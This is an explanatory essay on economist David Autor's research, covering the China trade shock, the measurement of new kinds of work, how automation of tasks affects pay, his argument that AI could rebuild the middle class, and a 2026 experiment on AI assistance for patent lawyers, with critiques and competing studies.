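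This method works only if demand in the other countries did not rise and fall with American demand for the same goods. A technology that hurt one industry throughout the rich world could also distort the results. As a check, the authors looked at the 1970s and 1980s and found that the zones that later faced the most Chinese competition had not been losing factory jobs unusually fast.

They estimated that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced the share of working-age adults in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure grew at a rate of $3,110 per worker per decade in a zone more exposed than three quarters of the others, and $1,600 in a zone more exposed than only one quarter. Over seven years the gap comes to about $1,060 per worker, which implies that the more exposed zone lost about six more factory jobs for every 1,000 working-age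 adults. They estimated that it lost 4.5 percent more of its manufacturing workers and that its average weekly earnings fell by 0.8 percent relative to the other zone. The share of adults with any job fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, so other local employers had not made up for the lost jobs. Few people moved away, and more residents received disability and other government benefits.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed the loss of 1.53 million U.S. factory jobs between 1990 and 2007, about a fifth of the decline in manufacturing, to Chinese competition. They counted only the part of import growth, slightly less than half, that they could trace to changes in China. Wellisz reports that in a later paper they put indirect losses, such as those at suppliers, at about 1 million more. They also linked the imports to more extreme voting and fewer marriages in the areas that lost jobs.

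In 2015 Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared the effects of trade and computers on jobs. Employment in commuting zones with a lot of routine work had polarized without falling overall, while zones that competed with Chinese imports had lost jobs. This suggests that the two forces did different kinds of harm, largely in different places.

### Objections, and who recovered

The national total is less certain than the local comparison, because comparing zones shows how much worse one did than another but leaves out effects they all shared, such as cheaper goods. American firms also buy parts and materials from China, which can help them grow. In 2018 Zhi Wang, Shang-Jin Wei and two colleagues added these purchases to a similar comparison of local areas and found that trade with China had raised total employment and real wages, with most of the gains outside manufacturing. In a 2016 paper,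 Autor and his co-authors had looked for benefits to firms that buy Chinese inputs and found none they could estimate reliably, so the net effect on jobs is still in dispute. Even if total employment did rise, the workers who lost jobs may not have been the ones who got the new jobs.

In 2019 Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales pointed out that the usual standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is, treat places with similar industries as independent evidence. Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart are not independent, because they tend to have good and bad years together. When the economists replaced the real import figures with random numbers, standard tests showed a statistically significant effect in up to 55 percent of trials, instead of the expected rate of about 5 percent. With corrected standard errors, the effect of Chinese imports on factory jobs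 remained statistically significant, but its size was much less certain.

In "On the Persistence of the China Shock" (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed zones were still depressed in 2019, nearly a decade after the growth of Chinese imports leveled off around 2010. Most of the lost factory jobs resulted in fewer people working, and only immigrants and native-born adults aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers. Places with few graduates and a narrow range of industries did worst. Even after allowing for generous estimates of what consumers saved on cheaper goods, they thought many zones had become poorer in absolute terms.

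Those data described places and could not show what had happened to individual workers. For a 2025 paper, "Places versus People", Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two new co-authors used records that follow people from job to job between 2000 and 2019. After 2010 the number of jobs in the exposed zones more than recovered, but the share of adults with a job stayed low and manufacturing kept shrinking. The new jobs were mostly in lower-paid services such as health care, education, shops and restaurants. They went largely to young adults who had been children when the imports arrived and to immigrants taking their first American job. Few went to former factory workers, most of whom stayed in the area and kept working but never fully made up their lost earnings.

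## New work, expertise and AI

Autor's research on computers and Chinese imports mostly explained how jobs disappear. His views on AI grew out of two later projects, one on where new kinds of jobs come from and one on how pay changes when machines take over part of a job. In 2024 he used them to make a hopeful argument about AI, which his 2026 experiment with patent lawyers only partly supports.

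### Counting new kinds of work

Economists had long suspected that new kinds of work make up for some of the jobs lost to automation, but nobody had measured this consistently over time. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller found a way to do so using Census Bureau files.

People who answer the census describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks look up each answer in an index of about 30,000 titles. When clerks keep finding a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. The researchers compared each edition with the one before and discarded rewordings of existing titles. For example, they did not count "Software applications developer" because the index already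 had "Software developer".

The bureau does not record how many people hold each title, so they estimated the number for each occupation:

jobs in new work = jobs in the occupation × (titles added since 1940 ÷ all titles)

By one estimate, roughly 60 percent of American jobs in 2018 were in kinds of work added after 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in factory production. Under this method, an occupation with a million workers and 100 titles, 60 of them new since 1940, would count as 600,000 jobs in new work.

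The 60 percent figure is approximate because it is based on the assumption that a new title has as many workers as an old one. Many new titles are specialties within older work, such as an electrician who installs solar panels, so the estimate does not mean that 60 percent of today's jobs would be unfamiliar to someone from 1940.

Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. After 1980, it was mostly in high-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Workers without a college education got mainly the low-paid new work, so the middle of the labor market shrank partly because new jobs stopped appearing there.

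The researchers also compared the text of patents from 1920 to 2018 with each occupation's job titles, which represent what it produces, and its task descriptions, which represent the labor it uses. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled the titles. A 1999 method for strengthening fingernails, for example, matched the occupation that includes nail technicians. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks, as a 1976 mail-processing machine did. Augmentation led to new titles and more jobs, while automation reduced employment and produced no new titles. The results held when the researchers used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents, which makes it more plausible that the effects are causal.

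Automation also seemed to have reduced demand for labor faster since 1980, without a matching increase in the benefits of augmentation, though the authors thought their measures were too rough to settle this. The history gives good reason to expect that AI will create new work, but it is much weaker evidence that this work will go to the people who need it.

### Two clerks

Critics of Autor's earlier work noticed that computers had reduced employment in routine occupations, but that pay in those occupations had not consistently fallen. In his second project, Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT explained this by asking which tasks the computers had removed (*Expertise*, 2025).

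Their theory assumes that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. Professionals file their own travel receipts, for example, because only the traveler knows what each expense was for. If a machine takes over a job's simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can enter the occupation and pay falls.

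Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them to solve problems and make decisions. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert tasks, such as computing prices and checking goods against specifications, and left counting, stocking and weighing.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
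|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while their numbers fell by almost a third. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, and their pay fell by 13 percent.

Autor and Thompson then tested the theory on 303 occupations. They compared government lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 and measured expertise by the words in the descriptions, since specialized tasks tend to need rare words that belong to one field. Where the required expertise rose, pay generally rose and employment fell relative to other occupations, and where it fell, the opposite happened. An ordinary drop in demand would have lowered both pay and employment, so this pattern favors their theory. They acknowledged that the number of accounting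 clerks could also have fallen because computers made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

Autor and Thompson applied the example to AI in a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). Forecasts often rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, but if the theory is right, such a ranking cannot predict whether pay in an occupation will rise or fall.

### The 2024 claim and its conditions

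In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), Autor argued that expertise earns a high wage when it is both necessary for a task and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, because few people can do the controller's job.

Autor wrote that computers had replaced people who followed rules and had made information easier to get, which raised the value of people who use it to make decisions, mostly college graduates. AI could reverse this because it can learn from examples and support judgment in individual cases. Used well, it could let more workers do some of the high-stakes tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors.

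Autor's model for this was the nurse practitioner, a nurse with advanced training who diagnoses illnesses and prescribes drugs, which used to be doctors' work. That change came from new training and new rules about who may treat patients, but he thought AI could make similar changes possible elsewhere.

*How one tech skeptic decided AI might benefit the middle class*, a *New York Times* article reposted by Community Jameel, said this looked like "a stunning conversion" for an economist known for studying the workers harmed by technology. Autor replied that the facts had changed. He had also attached conditions to his argument, which headlines about the essay tended to omit. Workers need basic training and experience before AI can help them with harder tasks, just as a nail gun saves time for a roofer but endangers a hobbyist. People must also choose to develop and use AI to support workers.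 He called his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". He added on the podcast *Pitchfork Economics* that spreading the benefits widely would take targeted investment, support for workers and regulation.

If AI fulfills this hope by letting more people do legal or medical work, the theory of expertise implies that those occupations will become more like the inventory clerks', with more workers and lower pay for the people already there. Autor accepted part of this, since he wanted AI to weaken the monopoly power of doctors and lawyers. A nurse who takes on harder work could still earn more than before, and patients could pay less.

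### Why he does not expect another China shock

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that AI's effect on American workers could resemble that of Chinese imports. Autor disagrees. He said on the podcast *Possible*, Lichtenberg reports, that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock". Chinese competition only hurt American firms, whereas AI can make the firms that use it more productive.

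That argument is stronger for firms than for workers, because a company can become more productive and still need fewer people, as Cabot Bank did. Autor told Lichtenberg that he worries less about a net loss of jobs than about AI eliminating some specialties while creating others, because the people who lose the old jobs generally can't take the new ones. His research on the China shock had found the same mismatch in factory towns. He therefore mainly rejects the idea of a general collapse in employment, but some workers could still suffer lasting losses.

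### Does AI extend judgment or replace it?

Autor's 2024 argument depends on AI still needing human judgment. He compared AI to a calculator and a chainsaw, and wrote that tools "generally aren't substitutes for expertise but rather levers for its application". If AI can handle a whole case better alone, a worker with less training can add little to the decision.

Recent results in medicine make this a serious objection. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. Such cases would often go to specialists, so the gap may overstate the AI's advantage. But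 the AI also did better on more typical emergency cases, scoring 80 percent to the physicians' 47. There are similar signs in law. In a blind study described in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former Google and Meta lawyers said that experienced attorneys often rate AI-drafted patents above human ones.

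Adding a person to an AI system does not always help. In a 2023 experiment, the MIT economists Nikhil Agarwal and Tobias Salz and two co-authors gave radiologists an AI system's predictions, which were more accurate than most of the radiologists working alone. On average, the radiologists did no better with this help, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that unless people can correct such mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a doctor or the AI rather than both.

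Other economists doubt the optimistic view for broader reasons. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed that wages could collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks are and machines eventually master all of them. New work would not prevent this, because machines could do the new work too. Acemoglu argued in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI may increase inequality even when it makes low-skilled workers better at some tasks, and he found no evidence that AI would reduce inequality.

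Autor's side of the argument is stronger for long and varied work. In October 2026 the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a demanding legal test, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). Professional rules also keep people involved, since a patent practitioner remains responsible for checking whatever AI writes. But those rules can obstruct his hope of opening expert work to more people. Experts interviewed by Work Shift did not expect people without law degrees to take over lawyers' work soon. The evidence already favors replacement for self-contained questions but is less clear for whole jobs, and AI is improving so quickly that its current limits are a weak basis for confidence.

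### The student paper he disowned

In late 2024 an MIT doctoral student circulated *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about an AI tool in a large company's research laboratory. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, and that the best scientists gained most because they could pick out the tool's promising suggestions. Autor thought this was striking evidence that AI rewards human judgment. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that he was floored, and Acemoglu also praised the paper.

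Autor and Acemoglu later doubted the research and took their concerns to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. In May 2025, MIT said publicly that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the research. Both professors agreed and said that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public circulation and from consideration at a leading journal. It did not disclose the outcome of the review, citing student privacy.

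### The patent-law experiment

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether working with AI makes people better at their jobs or only improves their work while they have it. Their experiment followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Patent law suits the question because a patent's wording determines what an invention's owner can protect, and lawyers learn to judge that wording through years of supervised practice.

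*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper, reports that the researchers randomly gave 90 lawyers access to InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool, while the other 43 worked without it. After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted patent sections from an imaginary inventor's notes and drawings, and those with access could use InFlow. At the end, everyone also corrected a draft full of errors without AI. Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used InFlow.

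Access to the tool raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The first gain is equivalent to moving up about 10 places in a ranking of 100 lawyers. Junior lawyers improved more than senior ones.

On the test without AI, by contrast, lawyers with at least seven years' experience who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* notes that both strong and weak scores became more common among them. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers who already understood the work deeply had improved their own skills.

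Google had a large stake in the study. All six of Autor's co-authors were Google employees, and the company ran the experiment, paid its direct costs and supplied the tool. The participating firms also did patent work for Google. MIT's human-subjects committee determined that MIT was not engaged in the research, while Google described the paper as independent research that Autor did during his fellowship. Random assignment and blind grading limit bias, and the finding about juniors does little to promote the tool. Still, a replication without Google would be very valuable.

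The small numbers are a bigger problem. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that only 91 lawyers completed everything. About two thirds of each group finished, so dropouts probably did not bias the comparison much. But only 24 juniors took the test without AI, and only seven of them had worked without the tool. If scores were about equally spread in both groups, a simple comparison of that size has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The juniors could have learned a good deal, or lost ground, without it showing in the results, so the contrast between juniors and seniors is suggestive at best.

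In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues observed 20 professionals. Experts more often broke a problem into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often copied its answers or handed over the task. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes how workers could reasonably accept advice from an AI that is usually right, yet never get the practice that builds expertise. In reply to Autor, a commentary in *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, warned that losing routine work could also cut off the supply of future experts.

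Beginners can still learn from AI in some settings. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a study by law professor Daniel Schwarcz in which students who first used AI to combine legal materials later applied the rules better without it. The AI had helped them understand the rules, so how beginners use it may matter as much as how experienced they are.

The patent experiment supports one part of Autor's 2024 claim, that AI can help less experienced people produce work closer to an expert's. It also supports his condition that workers need a foundation first, and suggests that using AI on the job may not supply one. But every participant was already a patent lawyer, so the experiment could not show whether AI would let a paralegal do a lawyer's work. It also had no AI-only group, so it could not show how much the lawyers added to the AI's drafts.
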